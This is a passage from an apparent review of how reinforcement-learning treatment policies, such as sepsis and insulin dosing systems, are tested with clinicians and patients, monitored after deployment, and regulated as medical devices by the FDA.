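In late 2025, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested how physicians respond to AI advice that is mediocre rather than absurd (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). They analysed complete responses from 228 US critical care physicians, who each read four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose a treatment for the next four hours. The study randomly assigned physicians to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one case without AI.

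For each patient, the system found the 100 most similar cases and compared mortality across 12 treatments, an average of about eight cases per treatment. This method is not reinforcement learning. In old records, the system's choices had a higher estimated value than the doctors' choices overall, but this advantage disappeared in the patients doctors would most want help with, those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those with widely differing treatment options.

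Five experienced intensive care physicians rated every possible treatment in advance. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

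None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice, and the advantage of the single recommendation was uncertain (p = 0.077). Physicians shown the single recommendation did make significantly better decisions than those shown options to avoid. They also did much better than they would have by always following the recommendation, so evaluating the system without physicians would have misrepresented its effect.

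A single recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8 to 27 percent. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so the physicians may not have been good at spotting bad advice. But many who saw poor advice followed it only partly, for example by giving the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These intermediate treatments were optimal far more often than choices further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made some physicians reconsider the case. This explanation needs confirmation because it comes from a secondary analysis and a few written comments.

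Offering several options did not help, because physicians chose a listed treatment more often whether the list was good or poor. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the system advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose a treatment on its list of options to avoid fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

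The result weakens the claim that more options automatically improve judgement, but it is not a fair test of set-valued policies. Tang and colleagues would offer only treatments with similar long-term value, whereas this system listed the two or three treatments with the lowest observed mortality, and these could differ greatly from one another. A list of good options might work better than a list of mostly poor ones.

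A system can also influence choices without recommending anything. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, from an overlapping team, describes a display that shows only how often clinicians gave each treatment to similar patients, not the outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that users could take the most common treatment as a recommendation.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

In the 2023 think-aloud study, participants found the system more useful when it showed which measurements had influenced its assessment of the patient, but they did not agree with it more often. One participant rejected a recommendation to start fluids because the chart emphasised low blood urea nitrogen, which did not seem a good reason to give them. An explanation can therefore prompt a useful objection, but it can also lead a doctor to reject a sound recommendation because the explanation is unfamiliar.

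Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report where 19 of the 38 doctors in the Imperial simulation looked. The screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation: the estimated advantage over other doses, the predicted change in mortality, the most important measurements, and the most influential past patients. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase.

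The simulation cannot show whether explanations improved safety, because every doctor saw them with every recommendation. A better test would randomly remove the explanations and compare how often doctors stopped unsafe advice. The 2023 dosing experiment compared advice with and without an explanation, but it measured changes in dose, not whether doctors detected errors. In both the dosing and eye-tracking studies, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not match their behaviour, so a survey in which doctors call explanations helpful is weak evidence.

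A chart of important measurements shows how the system used its data, but not what the data left out. If the policy is wrong because the records omitted how ill patients looked, the chart cannot show that missing information. Zhao warns that a plausible explanation produced after the fact may not reflect the real causes of an outcome. Showing how many similar patients received the recommended treatment would be more useful for finding unsupported recommendations, though it would not reveal confounding.

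### Harm that appears days later

Doctors can recognise a tenfold overdose immediately, but they are much less likely to notice a policy that gives slightly too much fluid at every step. An extra 100 mL per hour might look reasonable each time, but over 13 four-hour steps it adds up to 5.2 litres. Blood pressure may improve before the excess fluid does any visible harm, so each recommendation would look successful.

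Gottesman and colleagues point out that a patient may die days after these decisions. Doctors then usually cannot tell which dose contributed, and they can learn little from their own experience. If a policy raised mortality from 21 to 24 percent, a doctor who treated 100 patients would see about three more deaths than expected, but chance alone commonly changes the number by four in either direction.

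None of these experiments tested whether clinicians can detect this kind of harm. In the Imperial simulation, doctors made one decision for each patient, and in the 2025 trial, physicians chose a treatment for only the next four hours. The 83 percent detection rate therefore applies to visibly extreme doses, not to a sequence of individually reasonable ones. A display could help by showing the total fluid a patient would receive if staff followed the policy for another day, but doctors could not judge from it whether that total is too high for a particular patient, because that requires outcomes from many patients.

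### Recording what clinicians do

A log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss most of the behaviour in these studies. Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 mL per hour, the system recommends 300, and the doctor gives 150. The log would record an override, although the advice raised the dose by half. The Imperial team measured this influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

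which gives 0.25 in this case. A value of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor followed it completely. The calculation requires doctors to enter a dose before they see the recommendation. This takes time, so a hospital might ask for it in only a random sample of cases.

A useful record would also include how the system presented the advice, how quickly the doctor responded, whether the doctor asked a colleague, and the reason for any change. These reasons can reveal missing data. If doctors repeatedly cite heart failure, for example, developers should add it to the state or restrict the system's use in patients who have it.

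Outcomes after overrides are hard to interpret because doctors may override recommendations mainly in their sickest patients. Mortality could then be higher after overrides even if every override was correct. This is confounding by indication, since the severity of a patient's illness affects both the decision to override and the risk of death.

The log also matters when developers train the next version. After deployment, the behaviour policy in the data is the joint policy, because doctors' choices depend partly on what the system recommended. If the records show the doses but not the recommendations, developers cannot tell whether a dose became more common because doctors independently preferred it or because the system suggested it. They could then mistake the earlier version's influence for evidence of good clinical judgement when training the next one.

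## Testing with patients and monitoring after deployment

The doctors in those experiments treated written cases or a mannequin, so their decisions could not help or harm anyone. Finding out how a policy affects patients takes several more stages of testing, and a policy that passes one stage can fail the next.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Whether the estimated benefit holds in other hospitals' records | The influence of anything those records also omit |
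| Simulation | What happens when the policy's own choices shape the patient's next state | Whether real patients respond like simulated ones |
| Silent deployment | Whether the system works on live data | How staff respond to its advice |
| Limited use | Whether staff can use it, and frequent or obvious harms | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | The effect on outcomes compared with usual care | Rare harms, and effects elsewhere or years later |
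| Monitored operation | Rare harms and changes over time | What caused a change, unless some comparison continues |

The order of the early tests is flexible. A simulation takes few resources and can come before external validation. In simulation, the insulin policies trained on 4-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, although they had looked excellent when evaluated on old records.

### Testing a policy on other hospitals' records

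Research on septic shock illustrates both the value and the limits of external validation. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but trials give little guidance on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for this decision. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, treating whether to start vasopressin as an hourly decision for up to 120 hours. They then tested the rule on data from 628 more patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals across the United States.

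In the external records, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 percent interval 15 to 52). When treatment in a given hour matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

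A result that holds in three outside databases is unlikely to be a quirk of one hospital group, but different hospitals can share the same confounding. For example, doctors in both Boston and Pittsburgh may decide against a second vasopressor for a patient who is already dying. The patient then dies after treatment that departed from the rule, which makes following the rule look protective.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of only 1.46 for this association. An unmeasured factor with risk ratios of about 1.27 could make the association non-significant. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly be a confounder of that strength.

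The team also tested for an association that should not exist, between following the rule and whether death fell in an odd or even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This is not significant, but the interval includes an association as strong as the main one (1.23 when inverted), so the test was too imprecise to offer much reassurance.

The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer significant with 2-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that bedside use would need randomised trials. OVISS is a large study, but it helps choose which rule to test rather than showing whether the rule saves lives.

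### Why a policy may not transfer

A policy can perform differently at a new hospital because the hospital admits a different mix of patients, which changes the starting distribution p(s₀). Researchers can correct for this by reweighting if the original data contain enough patients of each kind. Patients in the same recorded state may also respond differently to the same treatment, which changes p(s′ | s, a). Reweighting the starting states does not correct for this, because the same recorded state no longer predicts the same response.

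The OVISS databases contain a likely example. At the onset of shock, 1 percent of patients in the Boston database were recorded as being on a mechanical ventilator, compared with 57 percent in Pittsburgh. The two groups had similar organ failure scores and norepinephrine doses, so the gap probably comes partly from how the databases record ventilation. Because ventilation is one of the rule's inputs, two identical patients could appear to be in different states, and receive different advice, if their hospitals record it differently.

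Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department raises both problems, because patients arrive earlier in their illness and staff have fewer test results. The Boston database and one of the other two external databases included only intensive care, so success there is weak evidence of how a policy would perform in the first hour after a patient arrives. A hospital should at least check how often its own patients fall into states the training data covered well, and whether each input is measured and recorded the same way.

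### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the system runs on data from current patients and stores its recommendations where the treating staff cannot see them. This tests the data feed first. A blood sample taken at 08:00 may not produce a lactate result until 09:10. A table made from old records may list that result under 08:00, but a live system giving advice at 08:30 will not have it. Live records also contain errors that staff correct later. If someone enters a weight in pounds as kilograms, a dose based on weight more than doubles.

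Researchers can measure the effect of these problems by running the same policy again on the corrected records a month later. If 8 percent of the recommendations change, the system tested in the retrospective evaluation was somewhat different from the one at the bedside. Researchers can also use silent deployment to measure how often the policy abstains and how often it goes outside its supporting data. Doctors who are not treating the patient can review alarming recommendations the same day, while the treating clinicians still remember why they acted as they did.

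Silent deployment is less informative for a treatment policy than for a sepsis alarm. Suppose the policy would give a vasopressor at noon and the doctor gives a litre of fluid. At 16:00, the policy makes its next recommendation for a patient who has had the fluid. Nobody observes how the patient would have looked after the vasopressor. Over 13 steps, every recommendation is for a patient whose earlier treatment the doctor chose, so the test may miss situations that the policy would lead to. Any estimate of the policy's benefit is still off-policy, although it uses fresh data.

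### The three trials of offline policies

Three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed were human trials, and they covered very different treatments. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that recommends insulin doses. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested one that adjusts electrical stimulation of the brain. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery.

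| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 inpatients, 5 days | None | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | No severe low glucose, and no high glucose with ketosis |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 patients, sessions of 5 to 20 minutes | Standard stimulation in the same patients | 20 to 55 percent less stimulation energy | Most tests found no significant change in symptoms |
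| Fan and colleagues | 16 outpatients, 3 months | None | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day | No count of adverse events; 3 cases went to clinicians for an override |

The three trials treated 36 patients in total, and none randomised patients between the policy and usual care.

Wang and colleagues prepared most carefully for the trial of their insulin-dosing system. They trained it on data from 12,981 inpatients in China, combining reinforcement learning with a training objective that kept doses close to those of doctors. In the first test, the system and 15 doctors chose doses for 40 past patients, and their choices were compared with an expert panel's. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Experts then compared plans for patients at a hospital that had not been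 used to develop the model. Without knowing which plans were the system's, they preferred them about 65 percent of the time. Finally, endocrinologists rated the system's advice at the bedside for 20 current patients.

These steps mostly measure agreement with experts, which is a sensible way to catch dangerous doses. However, a policy that dosed better than the experts would score worse than one that copied them.

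In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. Average glucose was lower on the last day than on the first, and the share of time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. Time below 3.9 barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, which is encouraging because the easiest way to lower average glucose is to give too much insulin. But these patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, and their doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway, so glucose would probably have fallen without the system. Without a control group, the trial could not measure by how much. No severe events occurred among the 16 patients, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 percent.

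Standard brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease run at a fixed strength that a clinician sets. Gao and colleagues tested a controller that changed the strength every 2 seconds, based on the last 20 seconds of a brain signal that tends to rise with the disease. The reward at each step was 0 if the signal was below a threshold and −1 otherwise, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for the strength used. Because nobody approved each change, the controller was built so that it could never exceed the clinician's setting. Experts also supervised every session.

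Patients visited monthly. At each visit, the team tried two to four policies, with a session of standard stimulation between them. They then retrained on the new data and used off-policy evaluation to choose which policies to test next. Early on, they collected data with a controller that picked stimulation strengths at random above a safe minimum. This exploration on patients was defensible because a poor setting lasts seconds and a clinician can undo it at once.

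The energy saving was significant in all four patients. The evidence that the treatment worked equally well is weaker. Gao and colleagues compared hand movement, tremor, patient ratings and the brain signal with those under standard stimulation, and took a p-value above 0.05 to mean similar efficacy. With so few patients and sessions, a test can easily miss a real loss of benefit. The learned policies ran for about 15 hours in total, too short to show side effects that build up over weeks. And because the team kept retraining, the results come from a series of policies rather than a single one that a hospital could adopt.

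The app in the third trial adjusted pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for men with incontinence. The men used it about five times a day and leaked less after three months. However, 11 of the 16 had had surgery only one to three months before, and continence often recovers during that period. Fan and colleagues say the findings are exploratory and cannot show that the app caused the improvement.

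There are other reasons to be cautious about this trial. The algorithm was rewarded when men completed their exercises and kept using the app, but not directly for choosing exercises that reduced leakage. The paper describes learning "without real-time exploration in patients", but it also describes a rule that occasionally tries an option other than the best-scoring one, which is exploration. The statistics also appear to contain an error. The reported z value for leaks is −5.56, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test described for these outcomes cannot give a z value larger in magnitude than √16 = 4 with 16 patients, even if every one of them improves.

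Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two more studies that used reinforcement learning with patients, one on insulin injections and one, the REINFORCE trial, on personalised messages about taking medication.

### Randomised trials

Randomising who receives the system's advice makes the two groups similar on average, even in unrecorded factors such as severity of illness and family wishes. No analysis of old records could solve the problem of these unrecorded differences.

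*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested a related insulin system in 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three centres. The trial randomised patients to five days of doses from either the system or senior endocrinologists. Patients spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6 percent with the doctors, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (−2.7 to 8.0). The team had decided in advance that the system would count as noninferior if it was less than 6 points worse. The lower limit of −2.7 meets that standard, whereas Gao's comparison of p-values could not show noninferiority. Ying and colleagues reported no severe glycaemic events.

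However, it is not clear that this trial tested reinforcement learning. Its abstract describes the system as AI-based, and a systematic review of such trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes it as machine learning-driven. The same caution applies to *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, a 12-week trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes. Average HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose, fell from 8.6 to 8.1 percent with the system and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent with a simple dose calculator. Still, both trials show that dosing software can be tested in a randomised comparison.

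A sepsis trial would be far larger. To detect a fall in mortality from 21 to 18 percent with 80 percent power, researchers would need about 2,700 patients in each group. Randomising individual patients also causes a problem, because a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. Randomising whole intensive care units avoids this, but patients in the same unit resemble each other, so each adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

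1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures their similarity. With 100 patients per unit and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 2, and the trial needs almost 11,000 patients. This goes some way to explaining why the existing trials measure glucose over days instead of survival.

The main outcome of a trial should be what matters to patients, even if the policy learned from a different reward.

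### Learning while in use

In digital health, researchers can randomise far more often. In a *micro-randomised trial*, software randomises each participant again at every decision point. A trial with two decision points a day for ten weeks randomises each participant 140 times, which gives 9,800 randomisations across 70 participants. HeartSteps, the activity programme described earlier, is a well-known example of this design.

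The usual target is the immediate effect of a message, such as the extra steps someone takes in the next half hour. A simple estimate is

(1/M) Σ [AY/p − (1 − A)Y/(1 − p)]

where M is the number of decisions, A is 1 if the program sent a message and 0 if not, Y is the number of steps that followed, and p is the probability of sending one. This is importance sampling again, with one great advantage. The program sets p itself, so researchers know it exactly and no hidden reason can influence the choice.

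An online algorithm changes p as it learns. One common method, Thompson sampling, sends a message with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that the message will help. If that estimate reaches 95 percent, the program withholds a message only once in 20 decisions, and each of those decisions gets a weight of 20. Researchers therefore often cap the probability of sending a message. A cap of 80 percent limits the weight to 5 and leaves enough comparisons for researchers to detect if messages stop working, but some participants will receive the option estimated to be worse.

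An algorithm that learns online will send too many messages if it counts only each message's effect over the next half hour, because a message that works today may annoy someone into ignoring the next ten. If the algorithm pools data across participants, one person's response changes what others receive, so participants are no longer independent and ordinary standard errors may be wrong.

Changing the algorithm halfway through a trial makes the results hard to interpret, so most of the design work has to be done before the trial starts. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella et al., 2022) gives guidelines for this work, using the example of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. It adapts a data science framework based on predictability, computability and stability. A team builds simulated users from earlier data and runs each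 candidate algorithm on them. The team checks whether the algorithm learns from the amount of data a trial will provide, whether it can run reliably in real time, and whether it still performs acceptably when the simulated users don't behave as its designers assumed. The last check matters most, because a simulator that shares the algorithm's assumptions will make it appear to perform better than it would with real users.

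Their later paper, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), concerns the trial itself. An online algorithm must protect participants and produce data that researchers can analyse afterwards. A failed data transfer threatens both, because the algorithm may then act on old information and record a probability it did not use. The paper recommends that teams plan in advance which failures to watch for and how the system will respond. For example, the system could fall back on a fixed message schedule with known probabilities.

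### Monitoring after launch

A policy that helped patients in a trial may stop helping after deployment if the hospital buys a new lactate analyser, admits older patients or adopts a guideline that starts vasopressors earlier. These changes, known as *drift*, affect different parts of the system, so death rates alone are a poor way to detect them. The triggers below are examples, and a hospital would need to set its own before deployment.

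| What to monitor | Example of a trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | An input is missing in 10 percent of decisions, up from 2 percent in the trial | Suspend advice that depends on it |
| Support | The share of decisions with too few similar past patients doubles | Limit use to the kinds of patient already tested |
| Recommendations | The average dose shifts although the patients have not changed | Look for errors in software or units |
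| Staff response | Doctors accept 98 percent of advice within 3 seconds | Find out whether anyone is checking it |
| Hazards | The system recommends a forbidden action | Switch off advice immediately |
| Outcomes | Mortality adjusted for severity crosses a preset limit | Suspend use and review the charts |

The first five can raise an alarm within days, but outcomes take much longer. A single doctor would probably miss the rise in mortality from 21 to 24 percent, and a hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year could mistake it for chance, which alone moves the annual rate by about 1.8 points either way. Monthly checks would need a method that allows for repeated looks at the data, such as the confidence sequences Bongers is developing.

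Monitoring can also become harder if doctors follow nearly every recommendation, because the records soon contain almost no patients who received anything else for comparison. A fall in mortality might then be due to better nursing or a milder flu season. One solution is to withhold the advice for a random 10 percent of admissions. Another, based on micro-randomised trials, is to randomise between treatments that both the system and the doctor rate as equally good. Either would need ethical approval and would be easier to justify while the benefit is still uncertain.

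### Rolling back a treatment policy

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a system, or to care without it. This is simple for a sepsis alarm, because each prediction can be used without the others. It is harder for a treatment policy, because its decisions depend on each other. The value Q(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the same policy will also make the later decisions. For example, a policy might give little fluid in the first four hours because it would then start a vasopressor early. If the hospital switches the policy off in between, the patient may get little fluid and no early vasopressor, a combination that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen.

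A rollback plan should list every patient whose treatment the system is currently influencing and require a clinician to review each one promptly. It should also restore the earlier version's data processing, because an old policy that receives states from new software may behave unlike either version.

Repairing a policy by retraining it on recent data takes time, because the new policy must go through at least some of the earlier tests again and may need a regulator's approval. The new policy is also trained on records that the previous version influenced.

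### What trial reports should contain

Two reporting guidelines apply once a system reaches patients. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care. Researchers should describe the system's intended use and version, its users and their training, changes made during the study, how often users followed the advice, and errors and harms. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard rules for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state, among other things, which version they tested, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, how the output contributed to decisions, and what error analysis they did.

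Both guidelines are useful here. Wang's figure of 90.2 percent adoption is the kind of result that should be reported under DECIDE-AI, and the guideline's items on harm would have exposed the lack of adverse event reporting in the incontinence trial. But neither guideline was written specifically for reinforcement learning. A report could follow either one without stating the reward, even though the reward defines the system's objective. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their system had no fully formalised reward function. The OVISS team followed TRIPOD+AI, which was designed for prediction models, not for policies that choose treatments.

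A trial of a reinforcement learning system should add:

- the full reward, with its weights and discount factor
- the available actions, the time between decisions, and what happens to the current treatment if a recommendation arrives late
- how far the policy departed from usual care, and how many past patients supported those departures
- the probability of each action, if the system explored or chose at random
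- the exact policy version behind every decision, and the rule for updating it
- what the system did after a clinician overrode it

The last two matter most for systems that keep learning. The CONSORT-AI group considered such systems but left them for a later version of the guideline because it judged the field to be still at an early stage. In a trial like Gao's, where the policy changed between monthly visits, a reader could not tell from a single version number in the methods section which policy was used for which patient.

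## What medical regulators require

Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI are voluntary, but medical device law is binding. A company that sells a treatment policy without the authorisation it needs breaks the law, even if its trial was excellent. The developer must therefore establish early whether the policy counts as a medical device.

In the United States, only statutes and regulations are binding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on how it interprets them, and a manufacturer may use a different approach from the one in the guidance if that approach satisfies the law. Draft guidance shows only what the agency is considering.

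### The four criteria for exempt software

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis or treatment of disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support software. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a bedside monitor.
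2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. It made a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January. That earlier version replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that FDA made such changes without public comment.

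### Applying the criteria to a sepsis policy

A system like the AI Clinician would read a patient's chart every four hours and recommend one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor.

The first criterion depends on how often the system's measurements were taken. FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples include hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the health record. A system that uses hourly vital signs would therefore fail this criterion. Averaging them into 4-hour windows would probably not help, because the software would still be processing the hourly readings. In another example, FDA does not object on this ground to software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure. Readings taken every four hours fall between these examples, and FDA acknowledges a continuum.

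The third criterion excludes software that gives a specific treatment directive. Software that lists options can meet the criterion, even if it ranks them. Since January 2026, FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception does not fit sepsis dosing well, because specialists disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressor. A set-valued policy would have a better chance of meeting the third criterion, because it offers a list.

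The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device, and choosing a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock is at least as urgent.

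FDA's examples also include a fluid tool that could be exempt:

| Criterion | Sepsis dosing policy | FDA's example of a daily fluid tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails if it uses hourly vital signs | Passes: it interprets one blood panel a day |
| 2. Medical information | Fails if its inputs are patterns | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations, not directives | Fails if it gives one dose where several are reasonable | Passes: it suggests several fluids |
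| 4. Independent review | Fails because the decision is urgent | Passes only if the clinician can review the basis |

The sepsis policy is therefore almost certainly a device, even if a doctor approves every dose. The exemption also covers only software for professionals, so an app that advises patients directly, like the one Fan and colleagues tested after prostate surgery, does not qualify. However, FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

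### What a clinician would need to review

A learned policy could in principle meet the fourth criterion for decisions made without time pressure. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer may describe to users. It recommends describing, in plain language, the intended patients, the required inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

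In two of FDA's examples, software is a device because it does not give clinicians enough information about the basis for its recommendations. The first suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The clinician cannot tell which inputs the software used, how the cases were distributed across sites, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The second ranks depression treatments by outcomes in a database of clinical studies, but it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

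A doctor can read a trial report and judge whether it applies to the patient. A policy learned from hospital records would have trouble providing a comparable basis for its recommendations, because the doctor cannot check its estimate of a dose's value at the bedside. That estimate depends on thousands of records and on assumptions about later treatment. The system could show how many similar patients received the dose and how they fared, but those outcomes may be confounded.

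The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable. FDA does not require proof that clinicians catch bad advice, and says only that some developers may need usability testing to see whether their design meets the criterion.

### Requirements for a device

Once a policy counts as a medical device, its developer usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it. There are three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the developer argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The developer also needs an investigational device exemption before starting a trial that poses a significant risk to patients.

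Manufacturers must also have a quality system that covers design and testing. Since February 2026, the US regulation for these systems has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. After launch, manufacturers must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

Guidance on the evidence for AI software is less settled. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists a January 2025 FDA draft guidance on the lifecycle management of AI-enabled device software and what developers should submit. A year later, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The decision support guidance still refers developers to a document with the same title, but links to the version published by an international forum of regulators.

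### Systems that adjust treatment themselves

A *physiologic closed-loop* device takes measurements from the patient and automatically adjusts treatment in response. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives examples, including systems that change fluid or vasoactive drug infusions in response to blood pressure. A sepsis treatment policy connected to an infusion pump would be such a system.

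FDA recommends that manufacturers consider several safety features:

- **Limits on treatment.** These can cover the dose, how fast it changes and the total over time. A limit on the rate alone may not be enough. At 250 mL per hour, a patient would receive 13 litres of fluid in 52 hours without the pump ever exceeding its limit. The total should include treatment to which the body has not yet responded.
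- **Fallback modes.** If a sensor disconnects, the device might continue at a preset dose and alert staff. Before automatic control resumes, it should ask what treatment staff gave in the meantime, so that its limits on the total still work.
- **Entry and exit criteria.** The device needs enough information about the patient before it takes control, and should tell staff what they need to know when it stops.
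- **Logs.** The device should record its settings, changes of mode and the number of clinician interventions, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure.

FDA also warns that automatic control can hide deterioration. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays at 68 mmHg while the device raises the vasopressor dose from 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The blood pressure alarm never sounds, although the patient needs four times as much of the drug. FDA therefore wants the display to show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

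Another recommendation is that if a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour and the device applies the same rules more often, the manufacturer should examine how the difference affects safety. The same concern applies to a policy trained on data with one decision every 4 hours, because a pump that ran it every 5 minutes would make 48 decisions in that time.

Much of the guidance assumes that the device controls a measurable variable, such as blood pressure. Engineers can then test how quickly the variable reaches its target and how far it overshoots. These tests would not show whether a policy trained to maximise survival saves lives. FDA asks manufacturers to consider the treatment's other effects on the body, but leaves the design of clinical studies to other guidance and to discussion with the agency.

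The document asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It also advises them to discuss their design and test plan with the agency beforehand. However, it is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning.

### Changing a policy after approval

Significant changes to an authorised device can require a new submission. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer make specified changes without one. In 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve such plans. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it the following August with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance applies to all three authorisation routes. It also covers when a change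 still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A plan has three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. For a sepsis policy, the plan might look like this:

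| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on new admissions, with the same inputs, doses and reward |
| Modification protocol | Test on the most recent six months of data, compare hazardous recommendations with the old version, and run the new version silently before release |
| Impact assessment | Explain who might benefit or be harmed, and how the limits on doses reduce the risk |

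The performance test is the weak point, because the developer has to estimate what would have happened if patients had received different doses. If mortality is 21 percent and the plan requires an estimate accurate to within 2 percentage points, the developer needs an effective sample of about 1,600 patients. The average effective sample in Gottesman and colleagues' test sets was 25.

If retraining substantially changes the recommended doses, old records will rarely show that the new version is as safe as the previous one, and the developer might need another trial. A change control plan is therefore better suited to changes that developers can check directly, such as support for a new laboratory analyser.

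A policy that updates itself after every patient is even harder to fit into this framework, because a plan describes specific changes and how the manufacturer will validate them. The manufacturer could fix the learning rule and the range of permitted doses in advance, then test many simulated sequences of updates. This approach is plausible for a policy that sends exercise reminders, but if the policy doses vasopressors, a harmful update could affect patients before anyone had enough outcomes to detect it.

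### The European Union

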